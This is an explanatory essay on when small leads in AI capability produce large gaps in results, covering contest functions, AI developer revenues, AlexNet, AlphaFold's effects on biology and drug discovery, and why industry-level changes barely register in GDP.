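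## When does a small lead in performance produce a large gap in results?

In Lanchester's model of battle, a slightly stronger army takes the whole battlefield, because the reward depends on which army is stronger, not on how much stronger it is. Some markets and scientific races work similarly. A small lead in a market matters most when one seller can serve everyone and buyers agree on which seller is best.

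### Superstars

In *The Economics of Superstars* (1981), the economist Sherwin Rosen gives two reasons why a few performers earn so much more than others who are nearly as good. First, copying is cheap, so a singer can sell ten million copies of a recording with no more work than a thousand. Second, products are imperfect substitutes, which means that more of a worse one doesn't make up for a better one. Most patients, for example, would pay more than 10% extra for a surgeon who saves 10% more lives.

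Perri (2014), in *Substitution and superstars*, argues that Rosen's model doesn't need the second part, since total earnings rise faster than talent simply because more talented people sell more. In Perri's own model, imperfect substitution explains why they also earn more for each unit of work.

Suppose a million people each want one comedy recording and value the best at $11 and the second best at $10. Copies cost nothing to make. If the second comedian cuts the price almost to zero, the first can still win every sale by charging just under $1. A product that is 10% better then takes 100% of the market, but its maker earns only about $1 million, which is the size of the lead multiplied by the number of buyers.

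### Networks, patents and priority

A lead in users can matter more than a lead in quality. Suppose each contact a person can reach on a messaging service is worth 10 cents a month to them. If 60 of their contacts use one service and 40 use another, the second service's features have to be worth over $2 a month more to win that person. Each person who joins the larger service for this reason widens the gap, even if neither service improves. Economists call this a *network effect*. It is weaker when people can easily use both services.

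Patents can turn a lead of hours into a monopoly. In 1876, Alexander Graham Bell applied for a telephone patent on the same day that Elisha Gray filed notice of a similar invention with the US Patent Office, and Bell got the patent.

Scientists also compete to be first, but the loser seems to do better than in a patent race. *Scooped!*, by the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein, examines teams working on the structures of the same proteins. The teams that published second received only about a fifth fewer citations than those that published first.

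### The contest formula

Economists often describe such competitions with a *contest function*, which turns the strengths of two sides, x and y, into a chance of winning:

chance that the first side wins = x^r ÷ (x^r + y^r)

The exponent r measures how reliably the stronger side wins. As Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya explain in *Contest Functions*, the formula follows if each side's performance is its strength multiplied by luck, and luck has a particular distribution that narrows as r rises. Strength has no effect on who wins at r = 0, and the stronger side's chance of winning approaches 100% as r grows without limit. The last column of the table shows how much luck typically changes a side's performance.

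| r | Chance with a 1% lead | Chance with a 10% lead | Chance with a 50% lead | Typical effect of luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 52% | 60% | a factor of 3.6 |
| 10 | 52% | 72% | 98% | 14% |
| 50 | 62% | 99% | almost 100% | 2.6% |

A lead is decisive when it is large compared with the effect of luck. When two sides are nearly equal, each extra 1% of strength adds about r ÷ 4 percentage points to a side's chance of winning, where r measures how strongly the outcome depends on relative strength. A side that is already far ahead gains almost nothing from further improvement.

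Repeating a contest raises r because luck averages out. When r is 1, a side with a 10% lead has a 52.4% chance of winning each round, a 68% chance of winning most of 101 rounds, and a 93% chance of winning most of 1,001. For that side, playing 1,001 rounds is equivalent to raising r from 1 to about 28. *Randomness in Competitions* (2012) shows the same effect in American professional sports. The weaker team wins about 37% of games in both football and basketball, but a football season has 16 games and a basketball season about 80, so the strongest team finishes with the best record 30% of the time in football and 45% in basketball.

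The formula can also give each side's share of a prize, such as a market. In a market, r is high if buyers want the same thing, can tell which product is better and can switch easily because they are not tied to long contracts. Models of patent races sometimes add a constant to the denominator to allow for the chance that nobody succeeds.

Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, points out that the outcome may depend on the difference between the two sides instead of their ratio:

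chance that the first side wins = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k(x − y)))

In the difference formula, k sets how much a lead raises the chance of winning, as r does in the ratio formula. Under the ratio formula, 110 against 100 gives the same odds as 1,100 against 1,000. Under the difference formula with k = 0.04, the stronger side's chance of winning is 60% in the first case and 98% in the second. Hirshleifer thinks the ratio formula suits open battlefields with full information, while the difference formula suits contests in which the loser can hide or the winner gets tired.

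For AI, choosing between the two formulas raises the y-axis problem again. A "10% lead" on the Epoch Capabilities Index means little because the index's zero is arbitrary and only differences in score are informative, whereas a 10% longer time horizon is meaningful. If each doubling of the horizon corresponds to five index points, the two formulas can describe the same contest. With r = 1 for horizons, a five-point lead, or twice the horizon, gives a 67% chance of winning.

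### Is human performance a threshold?

AI Impacts considers an argument that passing human ability is a threshold of this kind. An AI system slightly worse than people might earn very little, while one slightly better could replace them everywhere. This would make AI unusual, because few technologies overtake something as widespread and important as human work.

Software is easy to copy, which seems to strengthen the argument. The best surgeon can treat only so many patients, but a company can run many copies of a slightly better program. AI Impacts replies that copying can amplify a jump but is unlikely to create one, because all software is easy to copy and a new program usually replaces a slightly worse one that already had many copies.

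AI Impacts also doubts that human ability sits at a single level, because people differ in skill and an AI system that beats someone at one task will lose to them at another. AI Impacts would reconsider if people turned out to vary very little in an ability that matters in almost every area.

The evidence on how quickly AI crosses that range is mixed. Computers took more than 30 years to go from beginner to superhuman level at the board game Go, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020). They took about 21 years to go from beginner to high professional level at the video game StarCraft, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020). But AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) found that image classifiers took only three years to go from the level of an untrained person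 to that of a trained one.

If the question is when AI can replace professionals, the relevant range starts at the weakest professionals, not at beginners. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo programs beat the European Go champion in October 2015 and the world's top-ranked player in May 2017, crossing most of the professional range in 19 months. But even a narrow range can take a long time to cross. Systems that detect diabetic eye disease in photographs started just below the level of human experts and took around ten years to reach it, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*.

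There is better evidence that tasks differ. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) predicts that AI's time horizons on economically valuable tasks will differ by several orders of magnitude. Suppose time horizons are 100 times as long for one kind of work as for another, and both double every 3.6 months. The second would reach any given length two years after the first. If the second improved only as fast as Tesla's self-driving software, at about 0.6 doublings a year, it would take 11 years to reach the first's current length.

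Human performance is therefore more likely to be many thresholds spread over years than a single one, which is roughly AI Impacts' view.

### Were the precursors of Amazon and Bitcoin close?

In a debate about AI progress, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) disagreed about whether a system slightly worse than a transformative one would have nearly as much effect. Yudkowsky, who doubted it would, asked where to find the earlier company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's market value, or the cryptocurrency from a year before Bitcoin that had all but one of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth as many transactions.

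Nobody has an obvious answer. This could be because close precursors existed but earned almost nothing, or because there were none. Only the first explanation would show that a small gap in technology can produce a large gap in results.

Amazon was at first similar to Book Stacks Unlimited, which began selling books online in 1992, three years before Amazon, and never became a large company. But Amazon's value today depends heavily on things it added later, such as its delivery network, its marketplace for other sellers and its cloud computing business, which made more than half of its operating profit in 2024. Book Stacks had far fewer than 95% of the ideas behind Amazon's current value.

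Bitcoin's precursors had many of its ideas but lacked an essential one. Wei Dai's *b-money* and Nick Szabo's *bit gold* were proposals for digital money without a central operator, and neither became a working currency. Hal Finney built a related system in 2004, but it depended on a trusted server. Bitcoin, launched in 2009, gave strangers a practical way to agree on who owned what without one. As in the O-ring model, a design missing one essential part may be worth nothing, so a small difference in ideas produced a large difference in performance.

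Yudkowsky also mentions e-gold, a company whose customers paid each other in claims on stored gold. At its peak it handled about $2 billion in payments a year, far more than Bitcoin did in its first year. But prosecutors could charge the company, and its owners pleaded guilty to money-laundering and licensing offences in 2008. Yudkowsky argues that a 10% better e-gold would have been just as illegal, so an innovation had to be good enough to get past regulation.

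Bitcoin's imitators are a better test of small differences. Litecoin (2011) uses most of the same design and confirms payments faster, and Bitcoin Cash (2017) began as a copy of Bitcoin's records. In 2025 each was worth less than 1% as much as Bitcoin. This gap probably comes from network effects, since people prefer the currency that others already hold and trade. The gap supports Yudkowsky's claim that similar technologies can have very different results, but Bitcoin's advantage was having more users rather than better performance.

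### AI developers in 2025 and 2026

The two leading AI developers have recently swapped places. The table gives their *run rates* (recent revenue extrapolated to a full year). Most of the figures come from *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). The latest Anthropic figure comes from *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026). The latest OpenAI figure, which is partly a projection, comes from the newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026).

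| | Anthropic ($ billion) | OpenAI ($ billion) | Anthropic's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 1 | under 6.5 | over 13% |
| End of 2025 | 9 | about 21 | 30% |
| July–August 2026 | 65 | over 40 | about 62% |
| October–November 2026 | 81 | about 70 | 54% |

Anthropic's share of its combined revenue with OpenAI doubled in about seven months and then fell back. You and Bye suggest that coding agents reached a critical threshold of usefulness around the release of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in late 2025. That could explain why demand surged, but a small lead in capability is only one possible reason Anthropic gained more from it than OpenAI did. InterCapital (2026), an investment firm, estimates that businesses provide about 85% of Anthropic's revenue, whereas OpenAI depends mainly on consumers. Anthropic may therefore have gained more because it was stronger in the market that grew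 fastest.

By late November the two companies' best public models were tied at about 174 on Epoch's index, according to Parekh. The contest formula predicts equal shares for equal strength, whatever the value of r, and the 54% to 46% split is close to that. This is a weak test of the formula, because revenue lags capability and nobody has measured r for this market.

Even the remaining lead may be partly due to accounting. Anthropic reports gross revenue, before deducting its partners' share of sales. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) says this inflates Anthropic's figures compared with those of companies that report net revenue. Reducing Anthropic's run rate by 14% would erase its lead.

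Higher revenue has not brought a steady profit either. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 to an operating loss of $567 million in the third, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). That quarter it spent $5 billion, nearly 30% of its $17 billion in revenue, on short-term computing capacity. Unlike Rosen's singers, a slightly better developer can't serve the whole market at once, because every answer uses computing power even though copying the model costs almost nothing.

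Prices also suggest that neither developer has had a secure lead. OpenAI cut the price of its o3 model by 80% in June 2025, and Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by two-thirds that November. Falling costs explain some of these cuts, but a company without close rivals could have kept more of the savings. Parekh notes that the two companies' top models now have the same list price.

The gap between these companies and *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, looks more like a superstar effect. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated that open-weight models made up only 11% of businesses' language model use that year, down from 19% the year before. The lag was short but the difference in use was very large, though some of that difference probably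 came from worries about security, support and the Chinese origin of many open models.

The most lasting lead has been in chips. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, rose from about 65% in its 2022 financial year to 75% in 2025. In the 2021 debate, Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had guessed that Nvidia could not keep charging far more for its processors than they cost to make, since Google had caught up quickly with its own. But programmers had spent years writing software for Nvidia's chips, which gave the company a network effect that AI developers mostly lack, since a chatbot works just as well for someone whose friends all use a different one.

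Among the leading developers, small differences in capability may have contributed to large shifts in revenue, but those shifts have not lasted. You and Bye describe a feedback loop that could change this, in which better AI brings in revenue, revenue pays for computing power, and computing power produces better AI. If the loop were strong enough, a small lead might eventually grow into a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to overcome all rivals. So far, the loop has not kept even a revenue lead from shrinking. Between the summer and November of 2026, OpenAI's run rate grew by up to 75% and Anthropic's by 25%.

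## What followed the ImageNet result of 2012 and AlphaFold?

AlexNet, the program that won the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest, was only a few years ahead of the trend, but it changed how nearly everyone in the field worked. It was trained on two Nvidia gaming graphics cards, and its success contributed to Nvidia's lead in AI chips. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, was a bigger surprise to its field in 2020, but its effects have so far stayed mostly within research.

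### The ImageNet contest

The yearly ImageNet contest began in 2010. Researchers wrote programs to name the main object in a photograph, choosing from 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses for each image, and its error rate was the share of images for which all five were wrong. The organisers hid the test answers, scored every entry the same way and held a workshop each year to compare results, according to kube-dojo's *The ImageNet Smash*.

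The best program got 28.2% of images wrong in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 AlexNet, by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, got 16.4% wrong. (A version trained on extra images got 15.3% wrong.) If the earlier trend is a straight line, the size of the jump is

(25.8 − 16.4) ÷ 2.4 − 1 ≈ 3 years

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* also gives figures of 4 years, using the logarithm of the error rate, and 6 years, using its reciprocal. These versions seem more sensible, because cutting the error rate from 50% to 49% is much easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%. None of the figures reaches the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a jump. But the trend has only two points, so it is a weak guide to what 2012 would have looked like without AlexNet. According to zsjunai's *The Vision Revolution*, the runner-up that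 year had an error rate of 26.2%, slightly worse than the previous year's winner, so the older methods may have been close to their limit.

The following years make AlexNet look more like the start of a faster trend than a one-time jump.

| Year | Lowest error rate | Fall from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | — |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 9% |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 36% |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 29% |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 43% |
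| 2015 | 3.6% | 46% |

The ImageNet error rate fell by a smaller proportion in 2012 than in 2014 or 2015. If it had kept falling by the same proportion each year as in 2011, it would have reached 3.6% in about 2033. Programs reached that rate in 2015, making fewer mistakes than the better of the two people AI Impacts uses as a benchmark, who got 5.1% wrong.

### How a modest jump redirected a field

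AlexNet was a *convolutional neural network*, a program that learns which visual patterns matter by adjusting millions of numbers during training. Most of its rivals relied on hand-designed image features. According to A History of AI, within two years every entrant was using *deep learning*, which means training neural networks with many layers.

Researchers had a good reason to switch to AlexNet's method even though the jump equaled only a few years of earlier progress. Contestants choose among the methods available at the time, and AlexNet beat the best alternative by almost ten percentage points. The gap was hard to dispute because the test answers were hidden from contestants and all entries were scored the same way. The method was also cheap to copy, since it needed only graphics cards that any laboratory could buy. It kept improving as researchers added layers, images and computing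 power, so those who switched gained more each year.

AlexNet probably made the change happen sooner but was not its only cause. Yann LeCun had worked on convolutional networks since the 1980s, a similar network had won a traffic sign recognition contest in 2011, and neural networks were already spreading in speech recognition. Without AlexNet, another team might have shown the same thing within a year or two.

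Companies reacted quickly. Google bought the three Toronto researchers' start-up in March 2013 and the AI company DeepMind in January 2014. Facebook hired LeCun in December 2013 to run a new AI laboratory. In May 2013, less than eight months after the contest, Google began using a network much like AlexNet to let users search their own unlabelled photographs for things like "sunset". Google already had the photographs, the users and the computers, so it needed few of the complementary inputs that factories needed for electric motors.

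Demand for graphics processors took longer to grow. Nvidia's sales to data centres were $339 million in the financial year that ended in January 2016, about 7% of its revenue. They rose to $830 million the next year and $1.93 billion the year after. These figures include processors for scientific computing, so they overstate demand from AI, but even these broader sales did not surge until more than three years after AlexNet.

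Medicine was even slower to change. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised the first AI system that could diagnose a disease, diabetic damage to the eye, without a doctor interpreting the image. Some of the best evidence of a health benefit comes from a Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening with more than 100,000 women. Its results came in 2025, more than 12 years after AlexNet. Radiologists who used AI found 29% more cancers while reading 44% fewer scans, but finding more cancers doesn't by itself show that fewer women will die.

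### What AlphaFold's scores measure

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the chain cheaply from DNA, but finding the shape by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. Hill and Stein (2026) report in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* that researchers had published about 130,000 different structures since the 1970s, covering less than 0.1% of known proteins.

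Every two years since 1994, a contest called CASP has tested programs that predict a protein's shape from its chain of amino acids. Teams predict structures that other scientists have found but not yet released. The main score, from 0 to 100, is the average of the percentages of amino acids that a prediction places within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) of their measured positions. For example, percentages of 60, 85, 95 and 100 give a score of 85. The judges had long treated a score of 90 as equal to the accuracy of an experiment.

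Winning teams' average scores at CASP rarely passed 40 up to 2016. Google DeepMind's first AlphaFold averaged nearly 60 at CASP13 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 averaged nearly 90 at CASP14 in 2020.

The size of AlphaFold 2's jump depends almost entirely on how one treats the first AlphaFold's. Suppose scores had been rising by one point a year until they reached 40 in 2016. At that rate, AlphaFold 2's gain over the CASP13 result would have taken 30 years instead of two, so it came 28 years early. But if 2016 and 2018 mark the start of a new trend of ten points a year, it came only one year early. The result still surprised the field. Hill and Stein note that scientists had not considered the first AlphaFold good enough to replace experiments, and that some people who saw the 2020 results said they were in shock.

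### From the database to the laboratory

In July 2021 DeepMind released AlphaFold 2's code and 365,000 predicted structures, including those of almost all human proteins. A year later the free database covered more than 200 million proteins. Scientists everywhere got access at once but started using it at different times. *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) finds that the share of new experimental structures whose papers cite AlphaFold 2 followed an S-curve, reaching 20.5% for structures submitted in 2024. The first 18 months of data were enough to predict that growth would later level off.

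Other usage figures are harder to interpret. Google DeepMind (2025) says that more than 200,000 papers have used elements of AlphaFold 2 in their methods. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, found only about 41,000 papers that cited it directly. The rest are connected through a chain of citations, which they warn probably overstates day-to-day use. Hill and Stein found that about 2% of the 2024 papers in a database of important protein research cited AlphaFold's main publications, though some scientists surely use it without citing it.

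Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, of the innovation policy research group Innovation Growth Lab, compared individual scientists who built on AlphaFold 2 with scientists who had similar earlier records but did other structural biology. They also measured the effects of other leading methods in the field.

| Outcome | Difference linked to AlphaFold 2 |
|---|---|
| Experimental structures submitted | 45–49% more |
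| Papers per researcher | 2.5% more |
| Papers per laboratory | 5.1% more |
| Citations per paper | 28.9% more |
| Chance that a clinical article cites a paper | almost double |
| Clinical citations of a researcher's or laboratory's work | no clear difference |

The differences in papers and citations were similar for other leading methods, so they may come more from working at the frontier of the field than from AI. Ambitious or well-funded scientists may also be more likely to try AlphaFold, and matching can't fully rule this out. Google DeepMind supported the study, but the Innovation Growth Lab says it kept full control of the methods. DeepMind's summary mentions that the chance of a clinical citation doubled for papers, but omits that there was no clear effect for researchers and laboratories.

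The economists Hill and Stein found that, across the whole field, the number of experimental structures hardly changed after July 2021. This can be consistent with the 45–49% increase. If the scientists behind a fifth of all structures became 45% more productive, the total would rise by only about 7%, which would be easy to miss in noisy data.

The total also did not fall, so AlphaFold 2 has not replaced experiments. One reason is that its predictions are sometimes inaccurate. Another research team compared about 100 predictions with experiments and found that roughly 10% of the amino acids AlphaFold was "very confident" about were significantly out of place. AlphaFold also usually predicts a protein's default shape, while a biologist may need to know how that shape changes when the protein binds to a drug. Some scientists may also prefer to keep doing the work they trained for.

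Many researchers use AlphaFold's predictions to make experiments easier. In the most common experimental method for finding a protein's structure, scientists fire X-rays at a crystal of the protein and work out the structure from the resulting pattern. This is much faster if they can start from an approximate structure, such as that of a similar protein. Among X-ray projects on proteins with no close match among solved structures, the share using this shortcut rose from just under half by 21 percentage points after AlphaFold 2. By early 2024, more than half of the bids in this group that used the shortcut started from an AlphaFold prediction.

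### Which proteins scientists study

AlphaFold's clearest effect has been on what scientists choose to study. Hill and Stein compared about 500,000 proteins that had no experimental structure in 2021 (unsolved) with about 45,000 that did (solved). The predictions gave scientists new information about the unsolved proteins but little about the solved ones. If research on both groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate, any extra growth in research on the unsolved proteins is AlphaFold's effect. For example, if papers on solved proteins rise from 100 to 110 and papers on unsolved ones from 10 to 13.2, the effect is 20%, because 1.32 ÷ 1.10 = 1.2.

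By this method, research on unsolved proteins rose by 16 to 25% relative to research on solved ones, and by 35 to 40% in 2024 alone. The two groups had grown similarly before 2021, which makes the comparison more credible. Papers on unsolved proteins were also about 50% more likely to cite AlphaFold. One team had spent years trying to learn how sperm and egg cells fuse in zebrafish. AlphaFold predicted the shape of a sperm protein with no known role in reproduction. The prediction led the team to suspect that this protein joins two others to recognise the egg, and experiments supported the idea.

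Sun and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from different data. Before AlphaFold 2, the share of experimental projects that studied new kinds of protein was falling by 1.2 percentage points a year. The decline then stopped, and by late 2024 the share was 4.4 points above the old trend. The change was concentrated among proteins for which AlphaFold had produced high-confidence predictions, as one would expect if the predictions caused it. So even a sudden release of millions of structures seems to have taken several years to change the field's direction.

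### Why new structures have not yet led to new drugs

Most drugs work by attaching to a protein. Researchers first have to establish that the protein contributes to a disease, then look for molecules that attach to it, test the best ones for safety in animals, and finally run trials in people. Knowing the protein's structure helps most with the search for molecules, because chemists can see the gap that a drug has to fit. For example, scientists knew that HIV needed a certain protein to multiply, found the protein's structure in 1989, and used it to design saquinavir, which the FDA approved in 1995. That was unusually fast, because regulators hurried AIDS drugs through a process that normally takes 10 to 15 years.

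Hill and Stein looked for an early effect on drug research by counting published tests of whether molecules attach to particular proteins. They found no clear increase for the unsolved proteins in the three years after AlphaFold 2. The estimate is imprecise and leaves out tests that companies keep secret, but the result still differs markedly from what happened in basic research.

Hill and Stein think the more likely explanation is that scientists know too little about what the proteins with newly predicted structures do. They doubt that biologists had already determined the structures of the proteins that matter for medicine, because up to 4,500 human proteins may be suitable drug targets and approved drugs act on only about 15% of them. Basic research on how the newly predicted proteins relate to disease has increased since 2021 and may fill this gap in knowledge.

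Later stages would limit the gains even if chemists had good targets. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* gives typical rates for the three phases of human trials. About 70% of drugs pass Phase 1, which tests safety. About 33% pass Phase 2, which looks for signs that the drug works, and 25 to 30% pass Phase 3, which tests this in far more patients. The chance of passing all three is therefore

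0.70 × 0.33 × 0.275 ≈ 6%

Bilodeau (2026) reports in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* that AI-discovered drugs have tended to do better than others in Phase 1 but might not keep this advantage. Even if every drug passed Phase 1, only about 9% would pass all three phases. Doubling the success rate in Phase 2 would help more, but that requires knowing whether blocking a protein will make patients better, which researchers can't tell from its shape alone.

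### AI-designed drugs in late 2026

By October 2026 the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed. The table shows three of the most advanced candidates, with their status in mid-November.

| Drug | Condition | What AI contributed | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib | Psoriasis, a skin disease | Machine learning and physics simulations to choose among 13,000 compounds | Under FDA review |
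| Rentosertib | Scarring of the lungs | Choice of target and design of the molecule | Phase 3, with results expected in October 2029 |
| GB-0895 | Severe asthma | Improvement of an antibody | Phase 3, with results expected in late 2028 or early 2029 |

Zasocitinib looks like a good drug. In two large trials, 69 to 71% of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 to 13% on a placebo. Gardner (2026) reports in *Takeda’s $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers’ Sotyktu in head-to-head test* that it also beat Sotyktu, an existing pill that acts on the same protein. The FDA should decide whether to approve it in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). But Nimbus identified the compound in 2020, before AlphaFold 2's release, and the company's head of research rejects the label "first AI-approved drug".

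Rentosertib is a better test of what AI can add, because AI picked its target, a protein that no one had linked to lung scarring. In a 12-week trial with 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20 on a placebo. That is promising, but larger trials often don't repeat the results of small ones. Other AI drug candidates have failed, including Verge Genomics' drug for the nerve disease ALS, which did not get beyond an early trial.

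### Was Yudkowsky right about AlphaFold 2?

In his 2021 debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky used AlphaFold as an example of a threshold. He said AlphaFold 2, unlike the first AlphaFold, was good enough to start replacing other ways of finding protein structures. He added that neither had much affected the real world, because people could already design a vaccine in a day and bureaucracy took up the rest of the time.

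He seems right that AlphaFold 2 crossed a threshold of usefulness. Raising the score from 60 to 90 turned a winning contest entry into a tool that scientists routinely use. But "replacing" was the wrong word, at least for the first few years, because laboratories have kept doing experiments at the same rate.

His claim about the real world was easy to make in September 2021, two months after the release. Five years later it still holds for medicines, but AlphaFold has changed what many biologists study. Whether that counts as a small effect depends on how much one values research that hasn't yet helped patients.

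Bureaucracy is only part of the reason for the delay. Hill and Stein's results suggest that much of the drug research on newly predicted proteins has not even begun, so regulators can't be holding it up. Trials also take time for reasons other than paperwork. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine in about two days in January 2020, but it then had to wait for enough of the 30,000 volunteers in its main trial to catch the disease. Rentosertib's Phase 3 trial has to follow about 320 patients through a year of treatment. More money and more hospitals could help fill such a trial sooner but would not shorten the year of treatment.

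## Why do abrupt changes in one industry barely show in GDP?

AlphaFold changed what many biologists study, but structural biology is such a small part of the economy that the change would not be visible in gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces for final use. Most abrupt changes in a single industry are hard to see in GDP for the same reason. A less obvious reason is that an industry's share of GDP often shrinks after the industry becomes much more productive.

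### Hulten's theorem

Hulten (1978), in *Growth Accounting with Intermediate Inputs*, worked out how much a productivity gain in one industry adds to total output. For small changes in a competitive economy,

percentage rise in GDP = (industry's sales ÷ GDP) × percentage rise in its productivity

Suppose an industry's sales equal 1% of GDP and its productivity doubles. A doubling is about 70 successive gains of 1%, each of which raises GDP by 0.01%, so GDP rises by about 0.7%. If the doubling takes five years, it adds about 0.14 percentage points to annual GDP growth. US growth has averaged roughly 2% a year for 150 years (Jones 2026, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*), and an ordinary recession changes annual growth by far more than 0.14 points.

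*How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy* (Baqaee, 2025) explains why the effect on GDP doesn't depend on who buys from whom or how easily they can find substitutes. In a competitive market, every buyer values one more unit of a good at its price. If an industry with sales of $100 billion produces 1% more from the same inputs, the extra output is worth $1 billion, whoever buys it.

The formula uses all of an industry's sales, including those to other industries. Suppose farmers sell $40 of wheat to bakers, who sell $100 of bread, and the economy produces nothing else. GDP is $100, because the wheat ends up in the bread. A 10% productivity gain in farming raises GDP by about 4%, and a 10% gain in baking raises it by about 10%. The formula counts the wheat in both industries' sales, which total 140% of GDP, because better farming also gives the bakers more to bake.

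Anthropic and OpenAI had a combined annual revenue run rate of about $151 billion in autumn 2026, a little under 0.5% of US GDP. If both could suddenly produce twice as many answers of the same quality with the same chips and staff, the theorem implies that GDP would rise by about 0.3%. This is a rough estimate, since some of those sales are abroad and other companies sell AI too, so AI's true share of GDP could be higher or lower.

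### When half the basket becomes nearly free

The formula also works for losses. In an example from *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025), a technology that accounts for 20% of spending becomes 10% less productive, and output falls by about 2% once the economy has adjusted. But the formula is reliable only for small changes, because large ones change how spending is shared among industries. After a series of supply cuts, oil sales rose from 2% of world GDP in 1972 to almost 8% in 1980. Buyers couldn't easily replace oil, so they spent more on it as it became scarce. Baqaee calculates that the same loss of oil would have done four times as much damage in 1980 as in 1972.

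The opposite happens when something that is hard to replace becomes cheap. Suppose a household spends $100 on a fixed basket of goods, half of it on goods that AI can help produce. If that half becomes 10 times cheaper, the basket costs $55, so $100 buys 1.8 baskets. If it becomes 10,000 times cheaper, the basket costs just over $50, so $100 buys 2.0. The second technology makes these goods a thousand times cheaper than the first does, but the household can buy only about 10% more baskets.

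This result depends on the household wanting both halves in fixed proportions. Economists use the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, to measure how easily buyers switch between two goods. It is roughly the percentage by which purchases of one good rise relative to the other when its relative price falls by 1%. The goods are complements if σ is below 1.

| σ | Gain if half becomes 10 times cheaper | Gain if half becomes 10,000 times cheaper | Share of spending on the cheaper half, at 10 times cheaper |
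|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed basket) | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 9% |
| 0.5 | 2.3 times | 3.9 times | 24% |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 100 times | 50% |
| 2 | 5.5 times | 5,000 times | 91% |

Hulten's formula with a constant share gives the row where σ is 1. It therefore overstates the effect of large gains in goods that are complements and understates it for goods that easily replace others.

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol described how this slows growth over time. Playing a string quartet takes as many people and as many minutes as it did in Beethoven's day, but the players' wages have to keep up with wages elsewhere, so concerts become more expensive compared with manufactured goods. This is called *Baumol's cost disease*. Suppose half of spending initially goes on goods whose productivity grows 5% a year, half goes on services whose productivity never changes, and people want both in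 fixed proportions. The economy grows 2.4% in the first year, 1.3% a year after 20 years and 0.4% after 50, because a growing share of workers is in services.

Jones shows that the computer industry's share of US output has stayed between about 3 and 4.5% since 1985, even though computing became enormously cheaper. He takes this as evidence that other inputs limit how much computers add to output. But σ = 1 would also produce a roughly steady share, so the steady share isn't clear evidence of strong complementarity. Spending on AI is currently rising fast as AI gets cheaper, whereas spending on the cheap half of the fixed basket falls. New uses could explain the rise for a while even if AI and human work are complements.

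### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, build these ideas into a model of economic growth. Output requires many tasks, each of which either people or machines can do, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is below 1. Total output stays finite even if output of some tasks is infinite, because the scarcest tasks limit it. They call these scarce tasks *weak links*, in the spirit of Kremer's O-ring model. Jones gives the example of software, which is 2% of US GDP. He calculates that giving everyone an infinite amount of it would make the country only about 2% richer.

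Replacing all cognitive work would raise GDP more, but perhaps less than one would expect. Conversable Economist (2026), a blog by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, reports a calculation in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by 19%. The formula that Demirer and colleagues use for code and review also gives 19% if half of all work becomes unlimited, σ is 0.2 and nothing else changes. But the displaced workers would presumably do something else. If they could all switch to the remaining tasks and were just as good at them, output would rise by about 140% under otherwise the same assumptions. The GDP gain therefore depends heavily on how well displaced workers can do the remaining tasks.

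Jones and Tonetti expect faster growth mainly because machines improve faster than people. They estimate that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers'. If American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, 87% of the growth in *total factor productivity* (output relative to the combined amount of labour and capital) up to 2023 would not have happened. Automation also helps people find new ideas, which lead to more automation.

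Even so, growth accelerates slowly in the simulations. If AI continues past patterns of automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, income becomes infinite around 2060. That is impossible in a real economy, but it does imply very fast growth before then. Growth explodes only when machines take over the last weak links.

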